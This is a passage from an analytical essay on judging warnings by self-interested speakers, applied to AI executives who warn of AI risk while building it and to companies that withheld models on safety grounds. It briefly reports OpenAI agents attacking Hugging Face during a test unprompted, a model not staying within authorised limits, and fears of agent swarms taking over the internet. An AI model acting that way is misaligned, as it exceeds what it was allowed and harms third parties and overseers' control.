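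His conduct may have other explanations. He may lack willpower, or he may think that a national policy would make a difference to the climate but one house does not. Both are compatible with a sincere warning, although the second fits badly with telling an audience that individual actions matter. A speaker who admits the mismatch should therefore be more believable if he also gives a reason for it, provided that the reason would not suit an insincere speaker equally well.

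### When one speaker does both

Speaking against interest makes a bluff less likely and contrary conduct makes it more likely, but a single speaker can do both at once.

Suppose the manager of a chemical plant warns a town that one of the plant's tanks may burst, and his family lives next to it. The townspeople think there is a 5 per cent chance that the tank is dangerous. If it is, there is a 60 per cent chance that he will warn them. If it is not, there is a 5 per cent chance that he will warn them by honest mistake, and a further chance that he will warn them as a bluff. Half of sincere managers would leave their families where they are, because of schools and mortgages, but a bluffer always would. The townspeople should then believe in the danger as follows:

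| What the alarm does for the manager | Family's plans unknown | Family stays | Family moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
| May benefit him (5% chance of a bluff) | 24% | 17% | 39% |
| Harms him (1% chance of a bluff) | 34% | 31% | 39% |

If the manager's family stays, belief in his warning falls from 24 per cent to 17 when he might gain from the alarm. It falls only from 34 per cent to 31 when the alarm would harm him, because the townspeople already had little reason to suspect a bluff. If his family leaves, belief rises to 39 per cent in both cases, because the only remaining reason for doubt is that he might be honestly mistaken.

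An audience may also use his conduct to reconsider whether the warning harms him. If his family stays and he keeps his job, the townspeople may decide that he raised the alarm to get money for a new tank. The first row of the table would then apply instead of the second, and their belief would fall from 34 per cent to 17 per cent rather than 31. AI executives who call their own technology dangerous while building it invite the same suspicion. Whether the suspicion is fair depends on whether the speaker secretly benefits from the warning, which an audience cannot tell from conduct alone.

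The climate experiment happened to include a speaker of this kind. One of the six policies was a tax on petrol and electricity, and the researcher with the large house and high energy bill would probably have paid more of it than the one with the modest house. His house therefore made his advice more costly to him, but it also made him look inconsistent. Participants still supported the tax less when he recommended it. Perhaps few of them thought about his tax bill, since the story did not mention it, whereas the question about his house drew attention to the inconsistency.

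### Trust, belief and support for a policy

Listeners can change their opinion of a speaker without changing their opinion of the danger, or accept the danger without supporting the speaker's remedy. In Berinsky's experiment, people who read the Democrat's denial rejected the rumour as often as those who read only the non-partisan correction, but they supported the health care reform least of any group, at 37 per cent. People who read the Republican's denial had the most accurate beliefs, but their support for the reform was 48 per cent, about the same as among people who had read nothing. The difference in support between these two groups was statistically significant, though the evidence for differences across all five groups was borderline.

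The climate researcher's house also had less effect on support for policies than on his credibility. His credibility differed by 22 per cent of the scale's range (0.44 of 2 points), while support for most of the policies differed by about 5 per cent (0.2 of 4 points). For renewable energy, which was already popular, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Within each group, people who found the researcher more credible were much more likely to support his policy, but trust may not have produced all of their support, because people who already favour a policy may trust a researcher who agrees with them. The figures for nuclear power suggest this. Based on the correlation between trust and support, a 0.44 rise in credibility should have come with a 0.41 rise in support for nuclear power, but the change of house, which was assigned at random, raised support by only about half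 that much.

Attari and colleagues asked participants whether climate change was happening, but their main analysis used the answers to explain trust and support, not to test whether the researcher's home energy use had changed those answers. The study therefore gives little evidence on whether a speaker's hypocrisy makes people doubt the danger itself. A scientific consensus gives people many other reasons to believe in climate change, and one researcher's home energy use should hardly affect them. A warning that rests on one person's word is easier to doubt, because an audience that stops trusting that person has no other reason to believe the warning.

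These studies also mostly recorded what people said minutes after reading a short story. Attari and colleagues acknowledge not knowing how long the effects last or whether people act on their stated intentions. The solar campaign study is the main exception because it counted installations, but the campaign's volunteers were recommending a purchase rather than warning of a disaster.

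## AI company leaders who warn of danger while building the technology

The heads of several leading AI companies have said publicly that the technology they are developing could destroy humanity. Because they profit from it and are still developing it, listeners may suspect a sales pitch, or wonder why anyone who believed such a warning would keep building it.

### What the leaders said and did

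In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also called for government regulation, which would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". That June he said, in a remark some people think was a joke, that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

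In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

Their warnings then became milder for a time. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in late 2024, notes that by November 2023 Altman no longer thought everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay on AI's future mentioned no danger worse than job market upheaval. The next month, Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer".

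On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. He also cited an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which the agents carried out during a test without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He wanted AI companies to admit outside evaluators, and democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of development and seek agreements with authoritarian states. He did not propose to stop training new models.

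Anthropic went public on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest IPO in history, and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion in early trading. At the offer price it was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Amodei and his six co-founders together owned about 10 per cent, a stake that The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts at nearly $150 billion.

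Eleven days later, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for legislation and announced some voluntary steps, including a delay in training Anthropic's next model. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models that month (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

### Why sceptics discount the warnings

Some sceptics think that the warnings advertise the product. The media scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling a very powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he wrote. He accepted that the risks could be real and did not accuse anyone of lying, but he thought that the warnings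 helped to sell AI whether or not the speakers intended this.

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, thought the industry had used catastrophic scenarios before to get publicity and influence regulation. In September 2026 he complained that "this wave of PR has kicked up again, for probably similar purposes", according to Asianet Newsable. He called the fear of extinction "much more science fiction than science", though he took other risks, such as cyberattacks, seriously.

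Other critics think the companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gets the rules written for its own benefit. Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, said AI companies had nothing to keep rivals out and were "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation".

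The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this case most fully. Testing and auditing cost money that a new company may not have. Rules could also hold back the free models, many of them Chinese, that undercut Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei wanted a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, and the magazine suspects they would use it to form a cartel. A slowdown would also let them all spend less on training without any falling behind. The article adds that some of the evaluators Amodei favours have financial or personal ties to Anthropic.

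This argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere, and the magazine allows that he may mean well. It compares the campaign to an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". The phrase comes from the American South, where preachers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because they profited when the bans removed their competition.

Some critics simply accuse these leaders of inconsistency. An opinion article in Common Dreams points out that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that Amodei had put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent. Yet the company was about to sell its shares before any public authority could assess that risk or stop the technology. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026)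 that the natural reaction to people who believe such things and still build at full speed is to ask whether they are "some kind of death cult".

This complaint can lead to opposite conclusions about the danger. Some listeners may decide that the leaders do not believe their own warnings, and so worry less about AI. Common Dreams instead took the warnings seriously and wanted Congress to postpone the share sale until it had passed a licensing law. In this second response, the mismatch lowers the listener's opinion of the leaders but not the listener's belief in the danger.

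### Warnings that came before the companies

Scott Alexander collected evidence against the cynical explanations on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any AI business. Altman first warned about AI before OpenAI existed. None of them then had an AI product that fear could have helped sell.

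Amodei's proposed remedy, cooperation between companies, also predates Anthropic. In a 2017 interview, when he worked at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. This was about four years before Anthropic existed, which is evidence against the claim that he invented the idea to protect it. The evidence is weaker than his part in the 2013 debate, however, because OpenAI was already a prominent laboratory by 2017.

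Early statements show only what people believed at the time. A founder's fear can fade as his company grows, and he may keep repeating the warning because it has become part of the brand. Altman's softer statements in 2023 and 2024 could mean that he had changed his mind, or that investors and regulators were now listening. They count against the advertising theory, because OpenAI was raising huge sums in those years and should have had good reason to sound frightening. Amodei's 2026 call for a slowdown fits the sceptics' view better, since it came about two months before his company's listing. But it also came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which would explain the timing just as well.

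Alexander also argues that experts without company ties are just as worried. He cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over the future. That share is at the high end of what such surveys find. Grace and colleagues' paper on their late 2023 survey gave a range of 38 to 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Either way, many people with no shares in AI companies gave a similar warning. Researchers have also resigned from AI companies to warn of the danger, and some gave up a lot by doing so.

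The academics' views are better evidence about AI than about the executives' sincerity. They make it less likely that company publicists invented the danger, but an executive can repeat a widely held fear without sharing it. They help the executives' credibility only indirectly, because it is easier to believe that someone holds a view if many informed people with nothing to gain hold it too.

Obsolete cites an employee of one of the companies who had discussed the matter privately with most of the leaders and wrote that their concern was "usually" quite genuine. Private remarks are harder to explain as marketing than public ones, but this is one anonymous person's account of them.

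### Companies that do not warn

Other companies that profit from AI mostly play down its dangers, which suggests that fear doesn't help sell it. Obsolete reviewed public statements by the leaders of the biggest technology companies and found that Musk was the only current leader who had explicitly said AI could wipe out humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, compared the technology to a microwave oven. In September 2026 both men opposed a coordinated slowdown.

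Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought that warnings about AI were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

This is good evidence against the theory that warning of danger is a general way to sell AI, because Nvidia and Meta would gain as much as anyone from looking powerful. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so companies evidently prefer to advertise AI as helpful. He could answer that the commercials are for customers and the warnings are for investors, but Anthropic hardly needed warnings to impress investors when its sales were growing so quickly. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T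 debut on Wall Street*, reports that its revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026.

The rivals' behaviour is much weaker evidence about regulation. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. Meta spent years giving its models away, and rules on releasing them would have interfered with that. Fear could therefore hurt these two companies' profits while helping Anthropic's. But Meta does not fit well with the claim that regulation protects every large, established company. Platformer reports that Meta created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Perhaps rules on the most advanced models protect the companies that are ahead, and Meta was not one of them.

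An audience should apply the same test to reassurance. Huang had a reason to call AI safe whether or not it was, so his saying so is very weak evidence of safety. Ng also has a stake, because he invests in AI start-ups that strict rules might burden. Dismissing Amodei because he has something to sell and then trusting Huang would be inconsistent.

### What Amodei asked for and what it cost him

The content of Amodei's proposed rules tests the capture theory better than the fact that he wanted rules. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei opposed both, writing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. He also wanted a public agency to be able to block the training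 of new models, including Anthropic's.

Other details give the sceptics more support. Hot Air quotes a critic who says that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, when the most advanced models take about 10²⁷. A threshold at 1 per cent of that level could cover many smaller competitors, although Amodei says he wants rules that fall entirely or disproportionately on the leading companies. The critic also notes that the European Union had used the same number three years earlier, so Anthropic may have copied an outdated standard. When a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting leaked, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, described it as similar to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with regulation would not obviously choose the weaker bill, but one that wanted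 light rules for itself might.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to explain with the capture theory. Like Google and Meta, it opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models. A company that had been frightening people to obtain regulation should have welcomed the bill. But OpenAI's opposition does suggest that its leaders were less committed to regulation than they sounded in public.

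It is also unclear whether a call for a slowdown goes against a leader's interests. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes the suspicion that executives want to escape the cost of a race that nobody can win. If every company slows down together, each saves money and keeps its place. An appeal for joint restraint therefore requires less sacrifice than it appears to, and the steps a company takes alone are more revealing.

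Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the second essay. The rise made the founders about $13 billion richer on paper. But the price had swung widely since the listing and had recently fallen below $83, so one morning's rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the warning.

Part of the essay did work as an advertisement. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that its AI model, Claude, had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) connects the fall with that passage. Investors apparently found Claude's threat to software companies more alarming than its threat to humanity.

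The warnings in the prospectus are weak evidence of sincerity. Companies list every danger they can think of there, because shareholders can sue over risks that a company failed to mention. Leaders who did not believe the warnings would have included much the same ones.

### Mixed motives

A leader who warns of danger may have sincere motives, commercial motives or both, though sceptics and defenders often argue as if he could have only one kind. A purely sincere leader believes the warning and ignores its effect on the company. A purely commercial leader does not believe the warning and gives it because it helps the company. A leader with mixed motives believes the warning but also lets the company's interests influence when he gives it and what remedy he proposes. The invented numbers below illustrate how probable some of the evidence might be in each case.

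| What the leader does | Purely sincere | Purely commercial | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns before having an AI company | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Proposes rules that suit a large company | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Keeps building and sells shares | 30% | 95% | 90% |
| All three (the product) | 7.5% | 3.8% | 36% |

An audience that initially thought the three kinds of leader equally common should now put the probability of mixed motives at 76 per cent, pure sincerity at 16 per cent and purely commercial motives at 8 per cent. The early warnings make purely commercial motives much less likely, and the rest of the record makes pure sincerity less likely. A listener who was initially 80 per cent sure that the leader was purely commercial, and thought the other two kinds equally likely, should now be 41 per cent sure.

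The result depends mostly on the 5 per cent in the first row. That figure may be too low, since people who go on to run AI companies may like making dramatic claims about technology and so often predict doom without meaning it. If it were 25 per cent, the listener who started with equal odds would put the probability of pure commerce at 30 per cent. The calculation also treats the three pieces of evidence as independent once the leader's type is known, which is only roughly true.

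On this view, Serazio and Alexander disagree less than they seem to. A warning can help sell shares and still express a belief the speaker held before there were any shares. Self-interest is still a good reason to examine the speaker's proposed remedy closely, because it probably influenced the remedy more than it influenced his belief in the danger.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

This objection assumes that a person who thinks a technology might kill everyone would refuse to work on it. Many people would, but if others will build it anyway, a leader may reasonably ask how his own company changes the risk.

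Suppose the leader of an AI company expects a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if he stops and his rivals build AI without him, and an 18 per cent risk if his company takes part. He can then sincerely warn of the danger and continue building, because he thinks stopping would make a catastrophe more likely. If taking part raises the risk to 22 per cent, he should stop by his own standard.

The 18 per cent could arise as follows. His company has a one in four chance of building the dangerous system first, and would do it more carefully, with a risk of 12 per cent instead of 20:

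0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 20 = 18

But another competitor may also make everyone hurry. If his company's presence raises the risk from a rival's system from 20 to 25 per cent, the sum becomes

0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 25 = 21.75

or nearly 22. The break-even point is just under 22.7 per cent. If his company makes its rivals even 3 percentage points more dangerous, this cancels everything that it gains by being more careful itself.

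Amodei makes this defence, writing that a company that built AI carefully and shared its safety methods could lower the overall risk compared with a world without it. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it also makes rivals safer. For example, when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in it. If this lowered the rivals' risk from 20 to 18 per cent, the total would fall to 16.5 per cent.

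Amodei also gave reasons that have nothing to do with reducing risk. He thinks a pause is undesirable partly because AI will bring great benefits, and partly because he is confident that careful developers can make it safe. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that confidence. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might sincerely accept a risk that he would otherwise refuse, but he would also be accepting it for billions of other people who, as Common Dreams complains, have not been asked.

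Looking only at current chief executives also creates a selection problem, because an executive who decided that the work was too dangerous and stopped would no longer be running an AI company. Those who remain are all still building, however many others believed the danger and left. In the experiments on climate researchers, people forgave flights that seemed part of the job but not a wasteful house. Building AI resembles the flights because it is an AI company's job, although these leaders chose that job when they founded the companies.

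### Reasons to doubt the favourable estimate

It is much easier to show that a leader who believes his own warnings could keep building the technology than to show that he should. The defence depends on a small difference between the risk if he takes part and the risk if he does not. Both risks are large and uncertain, and the person estimating them owns part of the company. If his hopes lead him to understate the risk of taking part by 4 percentage points, he will estimate it at 18 per cent when an impartial judge would estimate 22. He would not notice the error, and a lie detector would not detect it, because he would believe his estimate.

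Amodei concedes one of the critics' main points, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence makes others race too, and that this is not worth it if even Anthropic's safety practices fall far short of what is needed. Amodei accepts that a company can set a good example without leading the field, but he thinks leading gives it more influence. Mowshowitz also found no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Anthropic should be able to build superintelligence safely, or how it would find out if it couldn't.

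The promise to stop has the same weakness. Amodei did not name a level of risk or a test result that would oblige Anthropic to stop, so nobody outside the company could show that he had broken his word. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing, about 80 per cent of it under contracts that it cannot cancel. The Korea Times gives a later figure of nearly $900 billion. These contracts weaken the promise, because keeping it would hurt the company financially. On the day of the listing Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Critics could quote this if the company did bend, which would hurt it, but much less than stopping would.

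Buterin objects that the careful version of the argument leads to the same recommendation as the openly nationalistic one, which is that because powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", we must build it first. Musk and Altman could use the same argument as Amodei, and Altman already hoped in 2015 that regulation would favour the good guys. But if three companies each think they are safer than the other two, at least two of them are wrong, so a leader should be less confident that his own company is the safest unless outsiders agree.

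The argument is also partly self-fulfilling. Each company continues because the others will, so the 20 per cent risk without that company depends partly on what the companies choose. If one stopped and said why, a government might act or a competitor might hesitate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the opposite presumption, that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should stop unless he has an extremely good reason not to. Alexander replies that if the most safety-minded companies stop alone, the least careful ones may be left to build it. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, finds this defence of the lesser evil deeply distasteful, but quotes Alexander as preferring that everyone pause or, failing that, that the companies most concerned about safety agree to pause.

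A leader who builds AI only because his rivals do should want a binding agreement that stops them all, so asking whether he would support one is a fairer test than asking whether he stops alone. Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still reject one that included every relevant country and company. If he would, his rivals are not his real reason for continuing, and his case depends on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that Anthropic can make it safe. Altman, Musk and Hassabis should face the same question.

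Some of the companies' influence on one another is observable. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment, as he would predict. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has given the evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Rivals do seem to copy good practices, but one copied promise that neither company has fully kept is little evidence that the race as a whole has become safer.

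### What a sincere warning is worth

Even listeners who are certain that Amodei is sincere still have to ask how much he knows. His long record of concern clears him of inventing the danger for profit, but it also makes his latest warning less informative. He feared superintelligence in 2013, before any system resembled it, so he might well have warned of it in 2026 whatever Anthropic's models had done. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that he would give the warning if the danger was real and a 50 per cent chance if it was not. Hearing it should then raise a listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5 per cent to only about 8 per cent.

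People who thought AI would become overwhelmingly powerful were more likely to start companies to build it, so it is unsurprising that founders hold this belief. They held it before they had the inside knowledge that is supposed to make them worth listening to.

Amodei's change of mind is the more informative part of his essay. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but in 2026 he supported it. A person who has long opposed a slowdown resembles the engineer who loves dams. The minister learns more from that engineer's rare objection than from a neutral colleague's. If Amodei would have changed his mind in 40 per cent of cases where the danger was real and 10 per cent where it was not, a reader who put the probability of danger at 5 per cent should raise it to 17 per cent. The approaching listing also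 gave him a possible commercial reason to change his mind, which would lower that figure.

Listeners can check some of his evidence without trusting him or Anthropic, because outside investigators examined the attack on Hugging Face and reported on it. His prediction that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months is harder to check, because he said only that it could happen. If September 2027 passes without a takeover, his critics will call the prediction another false alarm, and he will be able to say that the precautions worked.

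## AI companies that held back models or plans on safety grounds

A company that holds back a product because of its dangers gives up money, so it should be more believable than one that only publishes an essay about those dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic have cited safety as their reason for withholding three models, postponing a stock market listing and delaying a training run. These decisions differed greatly in cost, and some brought publicity that may have offset part of it.

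### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was publishing only a much smaller version because it worried that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some other researchers could build a similar model. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write the announcement.

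OpenAI then released the model in stages, starting with a version that had 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied how people might misuse GPT-2, how to detect its writing, how readers reacted to it and what biases it had.

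*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI had monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. The people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues thought that media attention to the announcement had prompted these discussions, which had declined by mid-May. The warning may therefore have briefly drawn attention to the misuse it was meant to prevent. The paper added that governments and skilled criminals were harder to monitor, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

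These findings do not quite show that the alarm was false, because the full model was not public during most of the nine months. As with Israel's alerts before the 1973 war, no harm would have been seen whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary. But the delay could not have protected anyone for long, because students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released the full one, partly to show how feasible replication was. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers.

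Opinion was divided at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged release had caused debate but some researchers still recommended it.

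By 2026 GPT-2 had become the standard example of an AI company's false alarm. In April, Parmy Olson's Straits Times column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* said that OpenAI eventually released the model "and nothing happened" except that people grew more curious about the company. In June the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called it "quaint, not dangerous". In September an opinion article in The Blaze (2026) said that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization". OpenAI had warned of spam and fake news and had never predicted the destruction of civilization, so critics are partly judging it against a much larger warning than the one it gave.

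Withholding GPT-2 was still a weak signal of sincerity. OpenAI had no product to sell in early 2019, so it lost no revenue, and most of the inconvenience fell on researchers who wanted to study the full model. The announcement attracted a lot of attention and mentioned that OpenAI was hiring. A laboratory that wanted only publicity might have done the same. But it would have had less reason to publish evidence, as OpenAI did nine months later, that hardly anyone had misused the model, because that evidence made the warning look exaggerated.

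### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, and criminals might use such flaws to break into computers. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, so they could find and repair the flaws first. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing.

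Olson suspected marketing. She pointed to the slick video accompanying the announcement, to Anthropic's hopes for a share sale, and to research going back to the 1940s which found that speakers can be more persuasive if they admit weaknesses. But she conceded that, without access to the model, outsiders could hardly tell how much the company was exaggerating.

An outside test soon showed that Anthropic had not invented the model's abilities for publicity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, but even one success would have shown that it could do what no earlier model had done in this test.

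The test could not show how dangerous the model would be in the hands of criminals. Real networks differ from simulated ones, and their owners may notice and block an intruder. Criminals would also have needed access to the model, and they would have been competing with companies using it to repair their software.

The test also could not settle Anthropic's motives. A company would have been glad to see a government confirm its model's capabilities whether it feared the model or wanted to show it off. A true warning can still be good advertising, especially when the danger comes from the same skill that customers want to buy. Anthropic might also have started with a few customers for a practical reason, such as lacking the computers to serve everyone.

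The length of the restriction is better evidence than the announcement. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In *AI #172*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the end of the wait, when Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with strong safeguards.

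A company that wanted only publicity would have got most of it in the first week, while the cost of keeping the model closed grew every month. However, every company needs some time to prepare a release, and only Anthropic knows when the model was ready to sell. The restriction also hurt software makers outside the selected group, who could not use the model to find flaws in their own software that criminals might later find with another model.

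Techtrenches.dev reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, despite the restriction. This is a reason to doubt Anthropic's ability to keep a dangerous model secure, but it is little evidence of whether the company believed the danger was real.

### OpenAI's shelved model and postponed listing

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the decision among that year's safety incidents and reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

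OpenAI gave up sales of a new flagship model, at least for a time, six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The decision is more convincing than most because the stated reason was also poor advertising. Business customers may be impressed by a model that can find flaws in any operating system, but they have little use for one that ignores instructions.

A company that cared only about profit might also have withheld the model, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and another attack by a model that the company knew to be unreliable could have brought lawsuits and new laws. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI believed its test results, but much weaker evidence about its motives. Outsiders could see whether the model went on sale, but they could not check the internal tests.

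OpenAI's postponed listing is much less convincing. On 11 September Sam Altman told Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything that was happening with safety. Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and said OpenAI needed to be free to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

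OpenAI may not have been ready. When it announced in June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, it said a listing "may be a while" because some things were easier as a private company. Later that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. A main consideration was the listing of Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had risen and then fallen sharply. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). She did not rule out an earlier date, but pointed out that the company had raised $122 billion in March, so it had no urgent need for money.

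OpenAI's decision to stay private until 2027 is barely evidence that it was worried about safety. If it had an 85 per cent chance of staying private when indifferent to safety and a 95 per cent chance when worried, a listener who started at even odds should now think it 53 per cent likely that OpenAI was worried. Altman did give up the possibility of an earlier listing, which Friar had left open, and he would have looked foolish if he had listed in December. But he could also present an existing plan as a matter of principle. Anthropic was then about to sell its own shares, and Hindustan Times called his remark "doubtless a cheeky dig at his arch-rival".

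The postponement also did not make any model safer. In the same interview, Altman said it was unacceptable to take something like a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. Staying private might make it easier for OpenAI to slow down later, but slowing down would be a separate decision, and it is the one that would require a sacrifice.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

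On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would wait at least six weeks, from November to January, before pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if he was dissatisfied with progress by January. The delay differed in that respect from the pauses that summer, when Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026).

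Anthropic planned to use a six-week delay in training its next model to protect its models from theft and make them behave as intended. It was moving well over 100 technical staff to this work, though smaller research projects would continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It also decided to wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on more capable ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had held back the general release of some new models and that Amodei called the delays costly.

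It is hard to say how much a six-week wait hurts Anthropic. Hindustan Times argued in September that a slowdown would barely affect the company's revenue, because its existing models were already good enough for most business users. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it could easily afford to wait. But he also noted its claim that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. If Anthropic believes this, judging the wait by revenue alone understates how much six weeks matter. Amodei made a similar point when he said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

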